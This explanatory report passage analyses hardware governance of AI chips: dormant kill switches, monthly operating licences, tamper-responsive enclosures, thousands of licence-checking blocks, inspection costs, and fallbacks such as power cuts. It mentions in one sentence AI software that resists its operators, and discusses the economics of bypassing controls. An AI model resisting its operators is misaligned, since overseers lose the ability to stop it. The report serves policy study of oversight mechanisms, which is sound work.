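A location check tests the device key and the network path, so it can replace a visit whose only purpose is to confirm that the chip is in the building. But it cannot detect a broken usage meter, so physical inspection can still be worth its cost for dormant features.

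The cost of inspecting chips for a dormant feature can only be guessed for now. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year with travel and support, and checks 1,000 chips in that time (Shavit's figure), each inspection costs $300. At that rate, 299 inspections would cost about $90,000 and 2,995 about $900,000. Shavit's worldwide plan would cost about $70 million a year, or 15 per cent of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. If each check destroys a $30,000 chip, the chips alone would cost about $9 million for 299 checks and $90 million for 2,995. An authority would probably reserve destructive tests for a few dozen chips a year, mainly to learn whether its cheaper tests are missing something.

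Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS could do much of this checking itself, given its budget and outdated technology. They suggest accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. They also suggest checking remotely first and sending inspectors to high-risk sites or after an anomaly. This makes good use of scarce inspectors if some visits remain random. Otherwise, an owner could avoid inspection by keeping a site's remote reports clean.

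These checks could be combined as follows for a register of 1 million chips held by 50 owners with 20,000 each. Every chip sends a daily attestation. Each day, at random times, the authority runs the one-second slowdown test on two random chips from each owner. Inspectors visit each owner twice a year, once by appointment and once without notice, and examine 30 chips each time. The slowdown tests total about 36,500 a year and, at $4 each, cost the owners $146,000 in lost computing time. The visits cover 3,000 chips a year, require three inspectors and cost $900,000.

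If the slowdown test recognises half of all altered chips, and its misses are independent, a year of testing has a 97 per cent chance of exposing an owner who has altered 1 per cent of a fleet. Spreading the tests over the year helps most against sudden tampering. An owner who alters all 20,000 chips faces 14 tests in the following week, and the chance of passing them all is less than one in 10,000. If the owner alters them only two days before the activation order, there is time for four tests, which have a 94 per cent chance of revealing the tampering. Even if they reveal it, the authority would have no working feature on any of the 20,000 chips.

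## Can chips be designed so that silent removal is hard or pointless?

An authority can use checks to detect that an owner has removed a feature, but not to restore it. Designers can instead try to prevent removal by sealing the chip in an enclosure that reacts to tampering, or by spreading the feature through circuits that the chip needs for its ordinary work. They could also make the chip depend on the feature from the day of sale, so that the feature is never dormant.

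### Enclosures that react

A seal is useful only if someone later inspects it, whereas a tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to tampering by itself. Petrie and Aarne describe one version in which a circuit constantly measures a conductor in the enclosure wall and can respond to a break within milliseconds. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages or radiation.

Enclosures that detect tampering usually respond by erasing secret keys. This suits a device whose keys are the valuable part, but not a dormant feature, because an accelerator can still train models without its device key. An owner who deliberately triggered the erasure would lose the ability to sign attestations but keep all the computing power. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the accelerator itself. It could use a stored electrical charge to burn out critical circuits, or change the state of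 one-time fuses all over the chip at once. The fuses have to be in the chip's original design, while the stored charge needs only simple additions around the chip.

The battery-free key that a chip derives from physical variations in its enclosure can have a similar effect. The chip loses this key if someone cuts the enclosure wall, so the designer can use it to encrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. But chips of one model normally share their firmware, so a single unencrypted copy could get every altered chip of that model running again. Petrie and Aarne point out that one disloyal employee of the maker could leak such a copy. Calibration values that differ from chip to chip would be harder to replace, unless the procedure for calculating them leaked too.

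As of April 2025, four commercial devices held the highest US government rating for physical protection, and Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A long dormancy period also gives attackers more time. According to a talk abstract from the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), traditional protections have limits against adversaries with unlimited time to study and alter the hardware.

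### Heat, repairs and batteries

An AI chip is harder to enclose securely than one of IBM's security modules, the small cards that banks and other companies use to guard their cryptographic keys, because it produces far more heat. IBM says its 4770 model draws at most 23 watts, while Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200 accelerator, about 50 times as much. An enclosure between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. An enclosure around both would need openings for air or liquid, and each opening is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that releases its heat at the enclosure wall.

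Repairs are easier to plan if each chip has its own enclosure, but a larger enclosure is quicker to develop because it needn't fit one particular chip. If an enclosure holds a rack of 72 accelerators and 3 per cent of accelerators fail each year, the chance that at least one fails in the first year is 89 per cent. At the 0.45 per cent replacement rate from the American supercomputing centre, the chance is 28 per cent. The owner could install spare accelerators and leave the failed ones inside, but only if the network can route around them. Otherwise someone trusted has to open and reseal the enclosure.

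Another problem is that these cards can fail permanently even when nobody tampers with them. According to the installation manual for the older 4769 card (IBM, 2021), the card loses its device key and never works again if battery power fails. Two coin-sized batteries power the memory, and the owner has to supply backup power while changing them. An accident that triggers a sensor also disables the card permanently. The 4770 must be stored between 1 and 60 degrees Celsius, because its sensors can permanently disable it outside that range.

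The hypothetical accelerator of January 2027 changes hands after two and a half years and may spend months in a warehouse in between. If its battery-powered enclosure destroyed the chip when the battery ran down, a careless broker could ruin a shipment of $30,000 chips. If the enclosure stopped monitoring instead, an owner could wait for the battery to run down and then tamper with the chip undetected. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the power on during shipment, as food is kept refrigerated, or using the battery-free keys described above.

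AI companies may pay for some of this tamper resistance anyway, to prevent theft of their models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for accelerators that protect valuable models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. But these companies want to be able to open their own machines, and a governance feature must be protected from them as well as from thieves.

### False alarms across thousands of chips

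If each chip's enclosure raised a false alarm once every hundred years on average, and each alarm destroyed the chip, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 1,000 a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. A training job on 10,000 chips would lose one every three or four days.

Radio-based detection shows how hard this is to avoid. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put antennas inside a server and recorded how radio waves travelled between them. To simulate tampering, they had a robot insert thin metal needles through the lid. Fans and temperature changes also altered the signal, so the team first recorded the server in normal use and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that varied most. In a ten-day test on a running server, the system then distinguished nearly all the insertions from normal operation. But that test included only 117 of the 170 places where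 a needle could go in, because the antennas covered the rest poorly.

The alarm threshold has to be low enough to catch attacks but high enough that false alarms don't keep stopping the machine. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) set the threshold just high enough to produce no false alarms in a desktop computer. Their system still detected every needle inserted into the case when it used a very wide band of frequencies, but it missed 77 per cent of them in a much narrower band. Regulators may not allow the wider band. A programmable reflector inside the case can improve detection, and changing its settings unpredictably makes the signal harder to fake.

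Neither experiment used AI accelerators, and neither was long enough to establish a rate of one false alarm per century. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate, a maker would need about 300 machine-years without a false alarm, such as 600 servers for six months. Ten days without a false alarm on one server can rule out only a rate above about 110 a year. Until much larger trials have been run, it would be safer for an alarm to lock the chip until an inspector has examined it than to destroy the chip. A false alarm would then cause the owner to lose some working time rather than the chip, but a skilled attacker would get more chances.

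### Thousands of small locks

A designer can also leave the chip unsealed and make the feature very laborious to remove. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, thousands of security blocks sit among the circuits that do the calculations. Each block has four main parts:

- a generator that produces a fresh 128-bit random number;
- a circuit that checks licence signatures, with the authority's public key wired permanently into it;
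- a counter that holds the usage allowance;
- a piece of essential logic, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on its address.

Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, and the block needs a licence for its latest random number before it will do its part of the chip's work. Each operation then uses one unit of the allowance. Cutting out a block also removes its switch, so data no longer reaches the right place.

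The estimated number of extra transistors is small. The signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. This does not account for the work of fitting the blocks into a crowded chip without slowing it down.

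The design's strength comes from repetition. If an attacker can defeat one block without damaging the chip 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of defeating 10,000 blocks in a row is about 1 in 22,000. At 99.99 per cent, that chance rises to 37 per cent, so the protection depends on how reliable an attacker's tools become. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend $100,000 on each chip, more than three times what the chip costs, so defeating the blocks must be very difficult as well as tedious.

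The multiplication also assumes that the blocks fail independently. A design error shared by all 10,000 blocks would make defeating them all no harder than defeating one. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several block designs that rely on different assumptions, including some without random numbers and some without cryptography. A block without cryptography would share a long secret with the authority, and each licence would reveal part of it. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licences, such a block would withstand guessing for only about another year. The scheme also assumes that every useful path through the chip passes through several blocks, that nobody steals the licensing key, and that the factory builds the chip as designed.

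This design is a poor fit for a dormant feature. Until activation, something has to make every block let work through without a licence. If that is a single fuse or signal, all 10,000 blocks depend on it, which removes the advantage of having so many. Each block could instead keep its own record of activation, but the activation order would have to change thousands of places on every chip. Petrie avoids the problem by having the blocks require licences from the first time the chip is switched on.

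### What anyone has built

Petrie's paper reports no prototype. The nearest public work is in two undergraduate theses from Princeton University, both dated April 2026. One of these, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), presents and tests a circuit description of an off-switch for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Engineers can use such a description to simulate a chip or as a starting point for manufacture. The switch recognised genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. It needed 1,376 clock cycles to check a command, or about 1.4 microseconds at a billion cycles a second. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area, which is reasonably close to Petrie's estimate of half a millionth for a single block.

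In *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) looked for a way to slow a GPU instead of stopping it. In simulations, reducing the number of shared memory banks, which hold data that many parts of the processor use at once, effectively limited performance. Malek then designed a circuit that does this while the GPU is running.

Both theses are mainly about controlling AI software that resists its operators, which is easier than stopping an owner who has tools and several years. Forzani's switch also turns the GPU off only when it receives a command, which an owner could block by isolating the machine. No published work shows thousands of licence-checking blocks operating together in a manufactured AI chip.

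### A licence from the first day

A governance feature that is always on has no dormant period during which someone could tamper with it. For example, a chip could need an operating licence from the day of sale, which the authority would issue automatically to every registered owner until policy changes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes CNAS's 2024 version of this licence as "the proposed ultimate kill switch", though in normal times it would work more like a free subscription.

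O'Gara and colleagues divide such a system into a licence, a meter that counts use, and a throttle that slows the chip when the allowance runs out. If these parts were switched on in the imaginary accelerator in January 2027, a renewal would go as follows.

1. The authority's server finds the chip in its register and writes a licence. The licence names the chip, has a higher serial number than the previous one, and grants 5.2 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 2 billion cycles a second, that lasts 30 days. It also states the oldest firmware version that the chip may run.
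2. The server signs the licence and sends it to the owner, over a network or on a storage device.
3. The chip checks the signature, the chip's name, the serial number and the firmware version. It rejects a licence for another chip or one it has already used.
4. The chip adds the new cycles to its allowance, and the meter counts them down.
5. If the allowance reaches zero before the next licence arrives, the throttle slows the chip.

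In January 2031 the authority can restrict owners by no longer issuing them licences, or by attaching conditions to the licences, so it doesn't have to send an activation order. If those owners' chips run constantly and renew their licences on different days, the chips slow down after 15 days on average and 30 at most.

The numbered licence would be easier for isolated sites to use than the embedded off-switch, because the chip sends nothing out. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Petrie's off-switch blocks must send out random numbers, which he estimates at about 10 kilobytes per chip, although 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes. A company that isolates its chips to protect its models may not want any regular outgoing message. However, the numbered licence needs secure memory that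 keeps the last serial number when the power is off.

### Why hiding the loss stops paying

All this works only if the chip is fail-closed, meaning that it runs at full speed only while the licence check continues to permit it. If the check instead had to send a signal to slow the chip down, a broken connection would leave the chip running at full speed. In a fail-closed chip, a broken connection slows the chip down, and the owner is the first to notice.

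| What happens to the feature | Result if it is dormant | Result if the chip always needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes it | Nothing until activation, which then fails | The chip slows down |
| Someone disables it through firmware | Nothing until activation, which then fails | The chip slows down, unless the new firmware grants permission itself |
| It sends false reports | The authority believes that activation worked | A copied device key brings no extra running time, but a meter that counts too little does |
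| The owner cuts the chip off | The order never arrives | The chip slows down when its allowance ends |
| The owner keeps old firmware | The chip may not understand the order | The chip rejects the next licence |
| The owner moves the chip secretly | The order never arrives | The chip slows down, unless someone forwards licences to it |
| It breaks by accident | Nobody notices | The owner asks for a repair |

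In the earlier example, an owner could spend $500 to remove a dormant feature and avoid an expected loss of $2,000. On a fail-closed chip, the same removal ruins a $30,000 accelerator. The owner instead needs a bypass, an alteration that removes the control and also supplies the permission the rest of the chip requires. If a bypass costs $3,000 per chip, it costs more than the $2,000 expected loss, which assumes a 10 per cent chance of restrictions. If the owner puts that chance at 30 per cent, the expected loss is $6,000 and the bypass is worthwhile, unless checks or penalties add enough to its cost.

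A successful bypass would still be hard to detect, since the owner could keep collecting a licence every month and the authority's records would look normal. Bypasses would also be easier to develop, because attackers could see at once whether an alteration had worked, as the cryptocurrency miners could with Nvidia's limiter. The authority would therefore still need to test randomly chosen chips by withholding permission and checking that the restriction takes effect.

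Owners could also build up a reserve of licensed cycles without altering anything. If licences count clock cycles and unused cycles carry over, a chip that runs half the time saves 15 days' worth a month. After a year, it could run at full load for six months without a new licence. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk and suggest usage reports as a remedy. An expiry date would also work, but the chip would need a clock that its owner can't stop. A front company could also obtain licences for a customer who would be refused, and someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone.

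### Outages and the power to slow a customer's chips

The most practical objection is that a fault at the licensing authority could stop legitimate work. With 30-day licences that owners renew a week early, the server could be down for a week before any chip slowed. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite or courier. Longer licences give more protection against outages but delay any change of policy. A one-year licence would let a newly restricted owner continue for up to a year.

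In Petrie's design, every allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts, so even a long licence would not survive a power cut. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks in each would need a billion new licences before it could resume work. A service that could sign 100,000 a second would take almost three hours, and a site without a connection would have to wait for a courier. Using 1,000 blocks per chip would cut the signing time to 17 minutes but weaken the protection. The design could store the allowance in permanent memory instead, but attackers could then target that memory too.

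A more fundamental objection is that someone would have a standing power to disable customers' chips. Nvidia compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It says its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. O'Gara and colleagues would limit governance features to the highest-risk hardware and could exempt chips such as gaming GPUs. That would protect a scanner with its own small GPU, but a hospital may also rent computing power from a data centre full of licensed chips, and could lose it if those chips were disabled.

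Slowing the chips instead of stopping them would reduce the harm. Petrie and Aarne describe a guaranteed minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke, and acknowledge that the level is hard to choose. If it were 10 per cent of full speed, a hospital might keep its most urgent services running. But 100,000 chips slowed to that level could together do as much work as 10,000 at full speed, which is still a large cluster. A designer could slow the links between chips more sharply, since separate small jobs depend on them less than a large training run does. The authority also couldn't repair a security flaw in a permanent minimum without the owners' cooperation.

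The licensing system also gives hackers a new target. Nvidia says a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". A thief who copied the signing key could unlock every chip that accepts it, and someone who destroyed all copies of the key would eventually disable those chips. Keeping backups in several places protects against destruction but gives thieves more places to steal from. Petrie proposes keeping the copies in certified security modules, requiring several parties to approve their use, and giving each batch of chips a different key. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would affect 5 per cent of the chips.

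Nvidia also warns that kill switches would damage trust in US technology. Buyers reacted to mere suspicion in the dispute over the H20, and a real licence requirement would give them a stronger reason to choose another supplier. O'Gara and colleagues reply that makers could publish the design of the mechanism while keeping the rest of the chip secret, so that customers could see what it does. This would help customers who fear hidden surveillance, but not those who understand the mechanism and don't want a foreign government to have it.

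Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a commercial precedent. Those licences add functions, whereas an operating licence can take away the chip's main function. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate extra costs of 1 or 2 per cent ordinarily, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. Nobody has published a measurement of how many sales chipmakers would lose by requiring an operating licence. It would probably put off more buyers than a dormant feature, because they would have to deal with it every month.

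### Short lives and varied designs

Chips may be replaced before attackers can make much use of a bypass. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators last about three years or that owners upgrade every two. If each generation fixes the weaknesses of the one before, attackers have to develop a new bypass each time. A bypass that takes two years to develop is useful for only one year on a chip that lasts three.

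Replacement also means that recent chips may supply most of the computing power at activation. Suppose a maker sells chips from 2027 to 2030, the computing power it sells doubles each year, and all the chips are still running in January 2031. The chips sold in 2027 then supply only 7 per cent of the total, while those sold in 2030 supply more than half. Even if owners have defeated the feature on every 2027 chip, the authority can still use it on the chips that supply the other 93 per cent.

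The argument is weaker if progress slows or old chips stay useful. With equal sales each year, the 2027 chips supply 25 per cent of the total. If chips last six years instead of three, the two-year bypass is useful for four years instead of one. Old chips may also become more valuable during a crisis, because a restricted owner who can't license new chips will keep any old ones that still work.

O'Gara and colleagues also recommend varied designs, so that one successful attack affects only some of the chips. If each design has a 20 per cent chance of failing during the dormancy period, using a single design means a 20 per cent chance of losing the feature on every chip. With four independent designs in equal numbers, the expected loss is still 20 per cent of the chips, but the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.16 per cent. Variety gives less protection against an owner who is determined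 to avoid control, because the chance that at least one design fails rises to 59 per cent and the owner can buy chips of that design second-hand.

When a flaw can only be fixed with new hardware, the old chips can remain important for a long time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a hardware feature to all leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that the new chips would displace the old ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. A repair might be simpler than a new feature, but if it took as long and work began in January 2029, the faulty chips could still matter until sometime between late 2032 and late 2036.

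## How many missing features would defeat an activation order, and what could replace them?

Suppose one million accelerators, each as powerful as Nvidia's H100, contain a dormant operating licence. If the feature fails on 2 per cent of them when the authority orders activation, 20,000 chips still run without limits. Whether those chips defeat the order depends on who holds them and what the authority wants to achieve.

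If 2,000 owners hold ten ungoverned chips each, none of them can train much. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would limit a training run to 10²⁴ operations. The paper calculates that one H100 running at half its theoretical speed would take 32 years to perform that many, and ten would take just over three years. The treaty would let owners keep ten H100s without monitoring.

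If one owner holds all 20,000, the same run takes 14 hours. In 58 days the owner could reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's order required a report. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, and 20,000 is within that range.

Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion. Even if new chips supply most of the world's computing power, 20,000 old ones can still do as much work as before. Unmonitored chips also become more valuable once the order takes effect, so someone could gather scattered ones by buying thousands of them.

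### The share that each purpose requires

An authority might only want to slow AI development as a whole. Suppose activation cuts each working chip to 10 per cent of full speed. If the surviving share is *S*, total computing power falls to

(1 − *S*) + 0.1*S*

of its earlier level. At 98 per cent survival this is 12 per cent, barely worse than the 10 per cent that a perfect feature would give. If only 82 per cent of the features survive, as in the earlier example of four years without checks, it is 26 per cent. Most training would still slow down a great deal.

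Preventing any large hidden run is much harder, because the authority must keep the number of free chips below what one such run would need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, four of which limit training runs to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The table covers the worst case, in which one owner holds every free chip. That owner is assumed to have a year to finish the run.

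| Goal | Free chips at which the goal fails | Surviving share needed among one million |
|---|---|---|
| Halve total computing power | 444,000 | 56% |
| Prevent a run of 10²⁷ operations | 32,000 | 96.8% |
| Prevent a run of 10²⁶ operations | 3,200 | 99.7% |
| Prevent a run of 10²⁵ operations | 320 | 99.97% |
| Prevent a run of 10²⁴ operations | 32 | 99.997% |

A 2 per cent loss is therefore compatible with only the loosest of these limits on training.

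The requirement also becomes stricter during the dormancy period. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in January 2027 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in January 2031. The authority could then tolerate only 40 free chips, down from 3,200, even if nobody tampered with anything in those four years.

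If a dangerous model already exists and the aim is to stop people running it, even scattered chips matter. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of GPUs can run on a few. Each of the 2,000 owners with ten free chips might be able to run a copy, so no realistic surviving share would be high enough to prevent this.

Incomplete coverage still has some value. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips cannot stop a secret data centre from using a forbidden new algorithm, but can keep the algorithm off the monitored chips. Under most plausible agreements, these would include the chips in all the largest data centres.

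### Whether anyone would see the cluster

A building with 20,000 H100s draws about 20 megawatts, which makes it hard to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The main clue is the cooling equipment, because a site with 10,000 chips needs large water-cooled systems that look out of place on a small building, while one with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. They cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.

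A site below that size, with 9,000 free chips, could still perform 10²⁶ operations in 130 days. Owners might also divide one training run among several sites, and Barnett notes that companies keep publishing research that makes this more efficient.

The 10,000-chip figure could be too high or too low. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

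Sales records help with smaller sites. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is 50 times the 20,000 in the example, so losing track of chips could weaken an activation order more than tampering would.

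### False confidence

Missing features also do harm because officials may have been relying on them. A government that counts on a licence check has less reason to keep a register, train inspectors or arrange with grid operators how to disconnect a data centre. In their timetable for bringing chips under control, Scher and colleagues assume that governments have already located clusters above 1,000 H100s, prepared secure buildings and trained staff. An authority that discovers the loss on the day of activation may have done none of this. For every 100 days it spends catching up, the 20,000 free chips could perform another 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

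*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises policy proposals that invoke on-chip meters and kill switches without assessing whether anyone can build them, what they would cost and which attackers they would withstand. Officials could make a similar mistake with an existing dormant feature by assuming that it still works because it shipped.

A partly failed activation also gives tamperers an advantage over honest owners. If a tamperer with 2 per cent of the computing power keeps its chips at full speed while every other chip slows to 10 per cent, its share rises to 17 per cent. If tamperers hold 18 per cent of the chips, their share rises to 69 per cent. They could train models that their law-abiding competitors couldn't, or rent out their chips at a higher price. Honest owners would then have good reason to demand that the authority withdraw the order, even though it had greatly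 reduced the total amount of training.

### Fallbacks outside the chip

The authority could turn to five other measures, most of which depend on knowing where the chips are.

| Measure | How soon it could work | Does it need a register of chips? | Does it need the owner's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring power and network traffic | Power now; traffic after more development | Not for power; yes for complete traffic coverage | Not for power, if the grid operator helps; yes for traffic, unless inspectors can enter |
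| Moving chips into monitored sites | Days for the largest clusters, up to two years for the smallest | Yes, or a search | No, if the state can compel the owner |
| Retrofitting a new control | Up to about four years | Yes | Yes, unless inspectors install it |
| Recall | Unknown | Only if compulsory | Yes, unless compulsory |
| Cutting the power | Probably hours, once the authority knows the site | No, only an address | No, unless the site generates its own electricity |

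Power readings are the quickest to obtain, because data centres already have meters. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Network traffic could reveal more. Baker and colleagues describe taps that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the owner has declared. Owners could fit taps to existing machines, but the analysis remains unsolved. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that taps work only if they catch all or almost all of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device to do this, but offers only a schematic design.

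Measurement alone also doesn't restrict anything. Avellar and Grunewald say that video inspections and location checks likewise detect violations but don't enforce compliance. The closest external substitute for a missing limit on links is to slow the cables. Scher and Thiergart describe 128 chips that keep fast connections to one another but connect very slowly to everything else. The group can still be used to answer users' questions, but it can't efficiently join a larger training run. Slowing the cables requires physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors don't have to see the owner's code.

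Moving chips into monitored sites would affect small owners most. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors and cameras. Smaller clusters would move into shared buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. The authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The first three deadlines are about how long clusters of those sizes would take to perform 10²⁴ operations. The timetable conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses, and no government has tried anything similar with AI chips.

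Retrofitting could restore some of what tamperers removed. New firmware is the fastest retrofit, but owners could refuse to install it. They would find it harder to refuse an added device if inspectors fitted it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years. Scher and colleagues estimate that fitting new controls to chips that are already tracked would take another one to two years. If the work began only when activation failed in January 2031, some chips might not have the device until the start of 2035.

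A recall would be faster for willing owners. At $30,000 a chip, buying the 20,000 free chips would cost $600 million, and buying all one million would cost $30 billion. Scher and colleagues also suggest cheap electricity for owners who move their chips to a monitored site, and payments for broken chips so that nobody repairs them secretly. But owners who tampered to keep computing power are the least likely to sell, so a voluntary recall would mainly collect chips whose owners would have obeyed the order anyway.

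Cutting the power is the most dependable measure, but it also stops harmless work and can't be done at a site that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort when monitoring leaves doubt, since someone can switch off every chip in a building from one point. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, but much harder once they have spread to personal computers.

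### How recent proposals rank these measures

Barnett and colleagues rate the measures by technical readiness. Inspections, continuous monitoring of data centres and tracking of chip shipments score "high", meaning no technological hurdle remains, and moving chips into declared data centres scores "medium". On-chip location tracking and on-chip limits score "low", meaning the technology lacks even a functional prototype. The two student theses from 2026 have since simulated simple versions of an on-chip switch and throttle, but no one has shown a hardened version of either in a commercial accelerator.

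Other proposals mostly favour the same measures. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations. Four include on-chip verification, four include kill switches and three include offline licences in firmware. Only Scher and colleagues would move chips into monitored facilities. The counts show which measures each proposal mentions, not how much it relies on them.

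Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology and could start soonest, though their effectiveness is unclear. They think devices outside the chip may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. They also think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but insecure chips may need replacing first. One plan from Harack and colleagues also relies mainly on devices in the data centre. They think states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

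The agreement among these rankings is weaker evidence than it appears, because several come from overlapping teams at MIRI, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. A halt requires strong assurance but little precision, which favours inspectors and power switches. A government that wanted to restrict only a few customers would value on-chip features more highly.

### Whether the fallbacks make dormant features unnecessary

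One reason to think they do is that the authority needs to find the chips either way. Scher and colleagues argue that owners could probably get around remote checks if nobody knew where the chips were. But once inspectors are in the building and can reach the power switch, the authority can stop the chips whether or not a feature survived. Barnett wants on-chip location checks only if they are always on, because a mechanism that can be disabled cannot prove that a chip isn't somewhere unauthorised. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the need for trusted on-chip features. It still calls for evidence about each piece of work, because totals are too coarse to expose covert projects.

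The argument for keeping the features is mainly about cost. At $3 an hour each, a million chips earn $72 million a day, or about $26 billion a year. If the authority is concerned about a tenth of them, selective licences put $2.6 billion a year at risk, while a general power cut loses the full $26 billion. Power cuts are also hard to target, since one data centre may serve thousands of customers. Baker and colleagues argue similarly that US controls on chip exports to more than a dozen countries affect harmless uses as well as military ones, and that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could replace some of those bans. Even Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant on-chip controls eventually, because finer control would allow more use of the chips with fewer inspections.

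The cost argument is convincing for chips whose features work, and the fallbacks are most useful for chips whose features don't, so an authority could combine the two by giving owners a deadline. Chips that confirm activation by then would keep running under licence, and the rest would lose power or move to a monitored site. In the example, inspectors would deal with 20,000 chips instead of a million. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is a year's work for 20 people instead of 1,000. The authority would need a register to identify the chips that haven't confirmed. The plan also fails for any chip whose owner can forge the confirmation, so inspectors would still have to test some of the chips that appear to have been activated.
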